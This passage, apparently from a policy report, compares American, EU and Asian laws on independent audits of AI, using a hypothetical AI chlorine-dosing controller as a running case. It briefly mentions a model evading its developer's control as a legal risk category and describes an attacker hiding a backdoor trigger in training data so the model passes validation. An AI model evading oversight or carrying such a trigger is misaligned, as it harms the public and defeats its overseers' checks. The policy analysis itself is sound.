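Between September 2025 and September 2026, four American states passed six laws about outside checks on AI. Three deal with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The other three cover AI in general, and none is aimed at the utilities that use it. Only Illinois requires an audit. California is writing rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire them, and Virginia ordered a study. New York and an earlier California law require developers to disclose whether and how they use outside checks.

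### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law goes further than those of California and New York because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's formal name, has two thresholds. A company needs an audit if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first crosses both thresholds if that is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, under which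 it must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

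The audit report must explain any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company covered, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

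The auditor does not have to test a model, and could probably complete the audit using only documents and interviews. The developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no minimum for that use.

The auditor also applies a standard that is largely the developer's own. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) criticizes California's law for not defining what counts as sufficient. A company could write in its framework that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The Illinois Act describes the framework in nearly the same terms, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had kept its promises even if those promises were very weak.

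### Would the audit catch the flood error?

The water plant's dosing model is far too small to count as a frontier model. By a common rule of thumb, training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter per example. Ten years of readings taken once a minute would provide about 5.3 million examples. Training a model with a million parameters on all of them 100 times would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 30 billion times fewer than the threshold.

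Suppose the supplier builds the controller on a frontier model that it rents from a large developer. The developer now needs an audit, but the flood error would still fall outside it because of how the Act defines catastrophic risk. The model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

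- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

An accidental underdose is none of these, even if it puts 200 people in hospital. New York's definition is almost identical.

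The audit is more useful against an attack. If a frontier model could break into water plants by itself and change their doses, that would be a catastrophic risk under the Act, and the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own plan for dealing with it. One check on the developer could then help protect many plants. But the audit happens only once a year, a developer can release a new model a week later, and the auditor has no power to delay a release. An Illinois town could not easily make up for these limits with an ordinance, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The town could presumably set conditions in its contract with the supplier.

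### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 introduces independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that a state agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to submit, which criteria they have to meet and when it can suspend them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

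The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require a company to "engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit" before it develops, deploys or operates AI in California.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Such an audit covers the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The definition has no size threshold, so it could include an audit of a dosing controller. If California later required water utilities to have such systems audited, the rules for auditors would already exist.

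Those rules are more detailed than the ones in Illinois. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client. It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months, and nobody on the audit team may negotiate for a job there during the audit. The report must disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

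An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. Such moves matter in a field where few people have the necessary skills and many of them change employers. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI policy, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

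### Laws that ask for disclosure or a study

Newsom signed SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and disclose how far it used outside evaluators. The final law does not include annual third-party audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a 2025 version that would have required them from 2030, a delay meant to give a young industry time to grow.

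New York followed a similar path. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act originally required large developers to retain auditors and report to the attorney general every year. That duty was removed before the governor signed the Act in December 2025, and an amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires one independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such requirement, only a duty to describe and disclose the use of third parties.

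The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill dated 29 July, would change this by requiring a yearly report from an outside verifier. From 2029, the verifier would need state accreditation.

Virginia's HB 797, enacted as the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), told a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. It places no duty on any developer or operator. The trade group Chamber of Progress had urged legislators to reject HB 797 as a "broad, mandatory" verification regime, but the enacted text requires only the study.

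### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the only one of these texts that provides for outside tests of the model itself. Its safety chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

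A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

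The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The AI Act is binding. It requires these developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can show compliance by signing the code or by other adequate means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

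The AI Act's concept of systemic risk is broader than Illinois's, and one of the Act's recitals mentions disruptions of critical sectors. An evaluator could therefore reasonably test how a general-purpose model handles readings from a water plant. But the code focuses mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and nothing in it directs the evaluator to examine a particular plant's sensors, limits or fallback dose.

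### One auditor, using any method

None of these laws requires a developer to have more than one auditor, to change auditors or to use an auditor whose methods differ from the developer's. Illinois requires the auditor to describe its methodology, and California will ask each IVO applicant for its benchmarks and methods, but all the auditors in either state could use the same benchmarks and methods. The EU code comes closest to a diverse check because it combines internal and external tests, but both teams could run the same benchmarks and miss the same flaw.

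The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists a greater diversity of approaches and expertise as a possible benefit of outside assessment. A single outside firm provides some of that diversity, but less if its staff learned the work at the same few AI companies.

Rotation would be a cheap way to get more. Suppose an auditor overlooks 30% of serious breaches because its methods do not suit them. If it comes back the next year with the same methods, it will probably overlook the same ones, so about 30% survive both audits. With a different auditor in the second year, equally good and with statistically independent errors, only 9% would survive. If the two auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two models that accept the same false statement gives about 20%:

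$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.195$$

The developer still pays for one audit a year, although a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. Financial auditing already has rotation rules. US law requires a new lead partner on a public company's audit every five years, and EU law generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten.

### Who should choose, pay and license the auditor?

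The main supporters of these laws compare them with financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and cites as proof Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, AI governance researcher Josephine Schwab draws the opposite lesson from the same case. Andersen was also selling consulting to Enron, and she argues that this relationship produced the bias that independence rules exist to prevent.

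Schwab's argument is stronger, since the threat to Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the consulting they could sell to audit clients. Illinois has no such board for AI audits and does not expressly restrict consulting. It does ban financial interests between auditor and developer, and a large enough consulting contract might count as one.

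#### Payment

All of these laws and bills that address payment let the developer pay the auditor. SB 315, SB 813 and the New York bill forbid payment that depends on the result, and California's two laws also refer to reasonable rates or compensation. Schwab objects that a developer that pays its assessor and decides whether to hire it again has considerable leverage over the findings. In IEEE's terms, the auditor lacks financial independence. No American state has chosen an alternative in which developers pay into a public fund and the state appoints the auditor, though Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the Act. The EU has a partial version of this, because the AI Act allows but does not require the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model.

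#### Access

An auditor in Illinois can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable, because a leaked model or a description of its weaknesses could do real damage, but they also give the developer some control over how the audit proceeds. The Act is unclear on whether "materials" includes the model itself.

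Under Illinois law, officials who ask for the audit report get a redacted copy, so they see less than the auditor does. The New York bill would let state officials inspect the full report. Schwab argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep findings from regulators.

#### Licensing

Schwab wants an independent body to accredit assessors, and would let developers choose their own only during a transition. California and the New York bill are moving in that direction, while Illinois relies on a general standard of competence.

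Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld, the Transparency Coalition's chief executive, testified in favour of the bill, saying that businesses would not work without audited financial statements and that the bill was a good first step.

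Legislators partly conceded Bennett's point in the final law by moving the start from 2027 to 2029 and requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Center for Democracy and Technology sees real benefits in outside assessment but considers it very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The lack of standards is a good reason to start slowly, but auditors are unlikely to develop standards for work that nobody pays them to do, so it is a weak reason not to start at all.

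Schwab also proposes that assessors, besides checking compliance, repeat the developer's capability tests, try to defeat its safeguards and judge whether its framework is adequate. Illinois requires only the compliance check and an assessment of internal controls. The extra tasks would add some diversity of method, but Schwab does not propose assigning them to different assessors.

### Should a verified developer get legal protection?

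A voluntary scheme needs a way to attract developers. An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered them protection in court. If an AI model or application injured someone after a private organisation approved by the attorney general had certified it, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

The nonprofit Fathom proposed SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026), and also supported Virginia's study. Fathom (2026) describes IVOs as independent, expert-led bodies that verify whether AI systems meet safety standards. The case for the presumption is that it rewards developers for inviting scrutiny and lets a court with little knowledge of AI rely on specialists.

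A developer would be buying legal protection as well as an inspection, so it would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have a reason to compete on leniency. If the dosing controller had such a certificate, people who fell ill after the flood would have to overcome the presumption, even if the certifier had never considered muddy water. The state could withdraw approval from lax certifiers, but probably only after somebody had noticed the pattern.

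The final law has no presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit in court, but the injured person can argue that it did not examine what mattered.

### Developer audits against the four conditions

Illinois will have a partial mandate from 2028, because its law is binding and requires a check with some independence. The other texts are voluntary or require no independent check. More states may follow, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

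| Text | Legally binding | Covers AI in infrastructure | Independent check | Diverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Only through the practices of large frontier developers | Yes, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor | No |
| California SB 813 | On the state agency and on IVOs | Any AI system whose owner volunteers | Optional | No |
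| California AB 1405 | On auditors, from 1 January 2029 | Any AI system that someone audits for compliance with state law | Sets rules for audits but does not require one | No |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in New York from 1 January 2027 | Only through the practices of large frontier developers | No, disclosure only | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study | No | No | No |
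| EU code of practice | No, but signing helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Through general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | No, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests |

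## Do other countries require it?

South Korea and Vietnam both have general AI laws in force that cover AI controlling a water supply, so they are the most likely places outside the European Union and the United States to require a check on the chlorine controller. Neither country requires an outsider to examine it before it goes into operation. Some other governments require outside audits of infrastructure operators, but those audits concern computer security.

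### South Korea: drinking water is on the list

South Korea's AI Framework Act, also known as the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and operates in a listed area. The list includes energy supply, drinking water production, the safe management of nuclear facilities and the main operations of transport systems, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The list omits communications networks, but a presidential decree can add areas.

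This definition covers any AI system that helps produce drinking water and could significantly affect people's safety, so the chlorine controller fits it more easily than the EU's. The supplier decides whether the system meets the definition before offering it, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

Article 34 sets out what follows. In the translation given by Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a company that provides high-impact AI must:

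- operate a risk management plan;
- have a plan for explaining the AI's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as that is technically feasible;
- operate a plan to protect users;
- assign people to manage and oversee the AI;
- keep documents that show what it did.

These duties are compulsory, but most require only that companies have a plan. The ministry publishes the details and may only recommend that companies follow them. The chlorine controller's supplier could plan for breakdowns by adding a second copy of the same model, and could put one of its own engineers in charge of oversight.

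#### Is outside verification compulsory?

The Act encourages outside verification without requiring it. Under Article 30, titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), the ministry supports certification that organisations carry out voluntarily. A company need only try to obtain certification before offering high-impact AI.

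Article 35 takes the same approach to impact assessments. Companies "shall endeavor" to carry them out, which means they are not mandatory, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. An assessment would also concern people's fundamental rights, so it might never examine how the controller doses in a flood.

Public purchasing gives suppliers some incentive to take these voluntary steps. State bodies must give priority to high-impact products that have undergone an impact assessment, and local governments run most Korean waterworks. A supplier that skipped the assessment could lose sales, but a utility could still buy its controller.

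In October 2025 BSA, a trade group representing foreign software companies, asked the Korean government to keep external certification voluntary and not to mandate external verification. According to Park, the government considered the group's views carefully, partly because of Korea's alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes.

#### The people who drink the water

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", which covers both AI developers and businesses that use AI in their products or services. It requires these operators to protect "users", who under the ministry's rules include companies that deploy someone else's AI.

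At the water plant, the supplier's protection plan would therefore cover the utility, which has its own engineers and controls the pump. The townspeople are "affected persons", and the only provision that protects them is the optional impact assessment. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, objects that "AI does not read contracts to decide whom to affect." He compares AI with environmental hazards, against which the law protects everyone a product may harm, not only its buyers.

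It is also unclear how far the utility has duties of its own. It sells water rather than AI, but a business that uses AI to provide a service can count as an AI business operator.

Enforcement is mild. The Ministry of Science and ICT can inspect a company and order it to correct or suspend a practice. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A supplier with no risk management plan in December 2026 would probably face an order at most.

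The presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments to the Act. Park wants the law to distinguish more clearly between developers and deployers, and to separate rules for AI systems from rules for the products and services that use them. He argues that general AI laws tend to duplicate existing rules, because the harm AI causes is usually tied to the traditional harms of each sector. He has a point about infrastructure, since the American rules on reactors and gas pipelines set stricter requirements for backups than Korea's AI law does, even though they don't mention AI.

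### Vietnam: an assessment before use

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, goes further. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone puts it into service, and again after a significant change. Article 13, as translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on the government's news portal, provides two routes:

- **Certification.** A registered or recognised assessment organisation must examine any system on a compulsory list. The organisation must be independent and technically capable, and state agencies monitor it periodically.
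- **Self-assessment.** The provider of any other high-risk system may assess the system itself, or hire one of these organisations if it prefers.

Vietnam's prime minister set out the route for each system in Decision 33 of 30 June 2026, which took effect on 15 August. The decision lists 46 types of high-risk AI, and the high-risk duties apply only to these, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

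One entry almost describes the chlorine controller. The English text in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists it under transport, but the entry covers "critical technical infrastructure, including water supply, drainage, and urban lighting systems". The AI must be able to intervene directly in the control system, and its outputs must take effect immediately or change the physical state of the infrastructure. A controller that sets a pump every minute meets both conditions. Power grids and telecommunications have no entry of their own, although "critical technical infrastructure" might include them.

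#### Who has to assess it?

In the translated list, the water entry appears to fall under self-assessment, as do all the other transport and infrastructure entries. These include AI that dispatches trains, keeps aircraft apart in flight or controls the power supply of an air traffic control centre. Only about half a dozen systems need outside certification, including AI that cuts off welfare benefits on suspicion of fraud and AI for large-scale biometric identification in certain court cases.

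An outside body must therefore examine AI that can stop a family's benefits, but the supplier can approve AI that doses a whole town's water. Including benefits systems on the list is easy to defend because wrongly stopping benefits does real harm, but leaving out all infrastructure is harder to defend on grounds of risk. The shortage of assessors may partly explain the omission. VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) reported in May that nobody could tell which organisations were licensed to do the work. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) noted that guidance on assessment methods was still to come.

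Moving the water entry to the certification route would add an independent check, but not a diverse one. The assessor would test the controller against Article 14, which covers risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, transparency and incidents. A good assessor might notice the gap in the training records. But Article 14 doesn't mention a backup, so a controller could pass with no runtime check, or with an identical copy as its only fallback.

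State inspectors provide some independent checking after the controller starts work. The law subjects high-risk AI to inspections periodically and when there are signs of a violation. However, when a provider explains its system to the authorities, it does not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. Inspectors could still test the controller by running readings from past floods through it, which requires access to the system but not to its code.

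#### Human approval as a way off the list

Many entries on the list apply only when AI acts without human approval. For example, AI that detects a dangerous fault and closes a bridge is listed only if it operates "without mandatory independent human verification". A company can avoid the high-risk duties by adding that verification, much as an EU supplier might avoid the EU's by pointing to a separate backup.

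This gives credit for a second check, and a person doing that check certainly differs in design from a neural network. But the list does not require that person to have separate instruments or specify how much time they must have.

The water entry has no such exemption. A utility could still argue that a dose awaiting approval does not take effect immediately, though it would change the state of the plant once someone approved it. If a person had to approve a dose every minute, they would soon do so without really checking.

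#### One platform for many systems

Article 16 could make common-cause failures more likely. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors that the prime minister lists to run on national AI infrastructure, to keep them safe, secure and under control. Dozens of water plants might then depend on one computing platform. National infrastructure under the law includes privately built facilities, so it need not be a single data centre. The risk depends on which applications the prime minister lists and how separate the facilities are.

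#### Deadlines and liability

The assessment duty has not yet taken full effect for infrastructure. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), infrastructure systems already running on 15 August 2026, or starting within six months of that date, have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Until then, the authorities can suspend an existing system that poses a serious risk.

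Tilleke & Gibbins point out that a provider of high-risk AI is also strictly liable for damage, even if it has complied with every rule. This may do more to encourage diverse checks than the assessment does, because a supplier that must compensate every customer who is poisoned has a good reason to insist on a fixed limiter, whether or not the law requires one.

Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 July 2026, separately requires operators of information systems critical to national security to carry out cybersecurity assessments, according to Mondaq. Like the EU's security audits, these assessments would not examine the dosing itself.

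### China: outside security tests and diverse sources

China has no general AI law, and Park thinks one is unlikely. He lists separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling AI-made content. At the start of 2026, AI in a Chinese waterworks or power station came mainly under cybersecurity law.

The State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure require operators to inspect their security and assess their risks at least once a year, either themselves or through a hired firm. A separate, stricter scheme grades computer systems from level 1 to 5. A qualified testing organisation must assess level 3 systems every year and level 4 systems every six months. If the chlorine controller ran on a level 3 or 4 system, an outsider would regularly test its security but not its dosing.

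In China, an operator that buys network products or services that may affect national security must apply for a government review. Under the measures in force since February 2022, the reviewers consider the diversity of sources and the risk that politics or trade disputes could interrupt supply. A second source helps if the first supplier stops deliveries, but it gives much less protection against an error that both suppliers' models share.

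China's power companies must also use one-way isolation devices to separate the networks that control equipment from their office networks. The current version of this rule took effect on 1 January 2025. This separation would stop a language model on the office network from sending commands to a substation, but staff could still follow bad advice from the model.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI but gives infrastructure operators no specific duty to have their AI checked. The government's September 2025 plan for AI in energy is mainly meant to increase the sector's use of AI.

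### Canada: outside reviewers for government decisions

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act influenced the Korean law, including its use of the term "high-impact AI", but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The federal government does have binding rules for its own departments.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and amended in June 2025, sorts systems into four impact levels. At level II and above, a department must consult at least one qualified expert, who can come from a university, a research organisation, another public body or a specialist contractor. At level IV, which covers decisions with very serious and lasting effects, it must consult at least two. The department must publish the review or a summary of it, or it can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

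Few rules anywhere require two outside reviewers for one AI system. The directive does, but the department chooses both reviewers, and they can use the same method. The directive also covers only administrative decisions about clients, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. A chlorine dose is not such a decision, so the directive would not apply to the controller even in a federally run plant.

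A Canadian bill on critical cyber systems would apply to private operators. An earlier version lapsed in January 2025, and the government reintroduced it that June as Bill C-8, which the House of Commons was still considering at the end of the year. As introduced, the bill would require designated operators in telecommunications, banking, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, and interprovincial pipelines and power lines to run cybersecurity programmes and manage risks from suppliers. Regulators could order an operator to carry out an internal audit. The bill would not cover municipal water.

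#### Ontario's chlorine alarms

In Canada, the provinces mostly regulate drinking water, and Ontario has rules that resemble a runtime check. In May 2000, bacteria got into a well in the town of Walkerton, and seven people died. The workers who ran the water system had not been measuring the chlorine properly and had entered false readings. The public inquiry concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak.

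Ontario now generally requires municipal treatment plants to measure chlorine continuously, with an alarm or automatic shut-off if the level goes outside set limits. The rule applies regardless of what controls the dose, so it would cover an AI controller. The measurement would also work in the flood, because the instrument does not depend on the records used to train the controller.

Ontario also requires an outside body to audit the quality management system of whoever operates the plant. But the auditor does not run the alarm, and the utility can connect the AI controller to the same chlorine instrument that the alarm uses. The American rules share this weakness. Ontario would come much closer to a diverse check if it required a second instrument for the alarm.

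### Infrastructure security law in five other places

Singapore and Hong Kong have the clearest duties to bring in an auditor. At the start of 2026, the laws of all five places treated AI like any other software.

**Singapore.** The Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires owners of critical information infrastructure to have it audited at least every two years. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity must approve or appoint the auditor, so the auditor is more independent than a developer's auditor in Illinois. The audit covers compliance with the Act and its codes of practice. A controller that sets a dose every minute would make about a million decisions in the two years between audits. The Act has no rules specific to AI, and Singapore's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary.

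Hong Kong's ordinance on the computer systems of critical infrastructure took effect on 1 January 2026. Designated operators must assess their security risks every year and arrange an independent security audit at least every two years. The ordinance covers energy, transport, communications and several other sectors, but not water, which the government supplies itself. It contains no separate duties for AI.

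**United Kingdom.** The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 do not require routine independent audits and do not mention AI. A regulator can inspect an operator, or direct it to pay for an inspection by someone the regulator has approved. For drinking water, the regulations normally apply to suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people, so a utility serving one mid-sized town would be exempt. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill to strengthen the regulations.

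**Japan.** Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, designated operators in sectors such as electricity, water and railways must notify the government before they install critical equipment or outsource its maintenance. They must then wait while officials review the plan for ways a foreign power could disrupt the service. The Act does not require regular independent audits or mention AI. Japan's separate AI law of 2025 relies on guidance rather than penalties.

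**Australia.** Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, many operators must maintain a risk management programme and send the government a yearly board-approved report. The programme covers physical and natural hazards, such as floods, as well as cyberattacks. The government can order an external auditor's report in limited cases, for instance if one of the most important operators does a poor job of evaluating its own security exercise. The Act requires no routine outside audit and does not mention AI.

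### Other countries' rules against the four conditions

Most of these rules are partial mandates. Vietnam would come closer to a full mandate if it moved the water entry to the certification route, but it would still have to require diverse checks.

| Rule | Legally binding | Covers AI in infrastructure | Independent check | Diverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Framework Act | Yes | In energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport | No, certification is voluntary | No |
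| Vietnam: AI law | Yes, with infrastructure systems due to comply by 1 March 2027 | If it directly controls water supply, transport or similar systems | State inspections, but the provider can do the assessment itself | No |
| China: cybersecurity rules | Yes | As part of an operator's computer systems, for security | Yes, for systems at level 3 or above | No, but reviewers of some purchases consider diversity of sources |
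| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | On federal departments | No, only decisions about clients | Usually outside experts, whom the department chooses | No, even with two experts |
| Ontario: drinking water rules | Yes | Through the chlorine level | Outside audits of management; the utility runs the alarm | Partly, but the alarm and the AI can share an instrument |
| Singapore: Cybersecurity Act | Yes | As part of designated computer systems, for security | Yes, every two years | No |
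| Hong Kong: critical infrastructure ordinance | Yes | As part of designated computer systems, for security, but not in water supply | Yes, every two years | No |
| United Kingdom: 2018 regulations | Yes | As part of an operator's computer systems, for security | If a regulator orders an inspection | No |
| Japan: Economic Security Promotion Act | Yes | As part of critical equipment, for security | Government screening before installation | No |
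| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Yes | Through the operator's risk management programme | Only in limited cases, by government order | No |

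## Should the law require it?

The lack of a full mandate could be an oversight or a sensible choice. The case for creating one has five premises:

1. AI systems in infrastructure have faults that their developers' own testing misses.
2. Operators share suppliers, so one fault can strike many of them at once.
3. Operators do not bear the whole cost of a failure, so they buy too little protection.
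4. A diverse check prevents more expected harm than it costs.
5. Weaker measures, such as guidance or liability, would not achieve the same result.

The premise about shared suppliers mainly concerns how widespread the harm could be, and the poisoning of one town would be reason enough to act. If any of the other four premises is false, a mandate would be unnecessary or wasteful.

### Faults that testing misses

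Testing misses some faults. The water plant's supplier will not find the flood error if it tests its model only on the old records. Thapa and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data. The model can pass standard validation because the trigger never appears in the test data.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Ghanem describes a study in which a model that looked for software vulnerabilities scored 68% on a widely used benchmark, but about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

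These examples do not show how often such faults cause harm in infrastructure. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for AI systems that control chemical dosing, so the costs and benefits of a check are hard to calculate.

### One fault, many operators

Suppose 1,000 water plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious dosing failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about one plant fails each year, and the chance of ten failing in the same year is less than one in a million. If every failure comes from one fault in a model that all the plants share, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all the plants fail together, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the shared fault does more harm because neighbouring utilities can send tankers and engineers to one town but not to 1,000.

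The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the widespread use of a few general-purpose models as a source of single points of failure. There is little direct evidence from infrastructure. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defence, and only 23 with how failures spread between systems.

#### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest large example involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the update, which made the security software look for a 21st value where only 20 existed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and could not restart normally.

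The update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*. The affected devices were concentrated in large organisations. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports disruptions at a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, including all the airlines on the list and about 75% of the top healthcare organisations and banks. The $5.4 billion estimate comes from the insurer Parametrix and excludes Microsoft. Parametrix's chief executive thought worldwide losses could reach $15 billion, according to the technology site Neowin.

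Diversity would have helped some of these companies. The update did not crash Mac or Linux computers, so an airline that could run check-in on either would have kept boarding passengers. If the water plant's AI system had been on an affected Windows server, a small industrial controller running a chemical formula could still have set the dose, but a limiter that could only block bad doses would not have kept the plant running.

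Releasing the update in stages would also have been cheaper than adding a second supplier. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the machines, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

#### Cloud outages

The insurer Parametrix found in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* that industries reliant on physical computers took longer to recover from the CrowdStrike outage. It warned other insurers not to model cloud failures on that event alone. Two outages in late 2025 had different causes.

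On 20 October, a database service in Amazon's main Virginia cloud region lost its internet address. For resilience, Amazon ran three copies of the program that managed such addresses, in separate zones. One slow copy installed an outdated address plan, and another deleted that plan during a routine clean-up. Full recovery took about 15 hours, and the website Downdetector received more than 17 million problem reports. The copies were redundant but not diverse, and their interaction caused the failure. A utility with a local fallback could have carried on, but one that relied on two AI suppliers in that region might not have.

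Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November, a data file used by its machine learning bot detector doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit. This crashed the software that routes traffic, causing about three hours of severe disruption. A second bot detector would have helped only if Cloudflare had also let traffic flow when the first one failed.

None of these outages involved an AI system that made the same bad decision at many plants. They are good evidence that shared suppliers can spread a failure, but weak evidence of how often a shared model would cause one.

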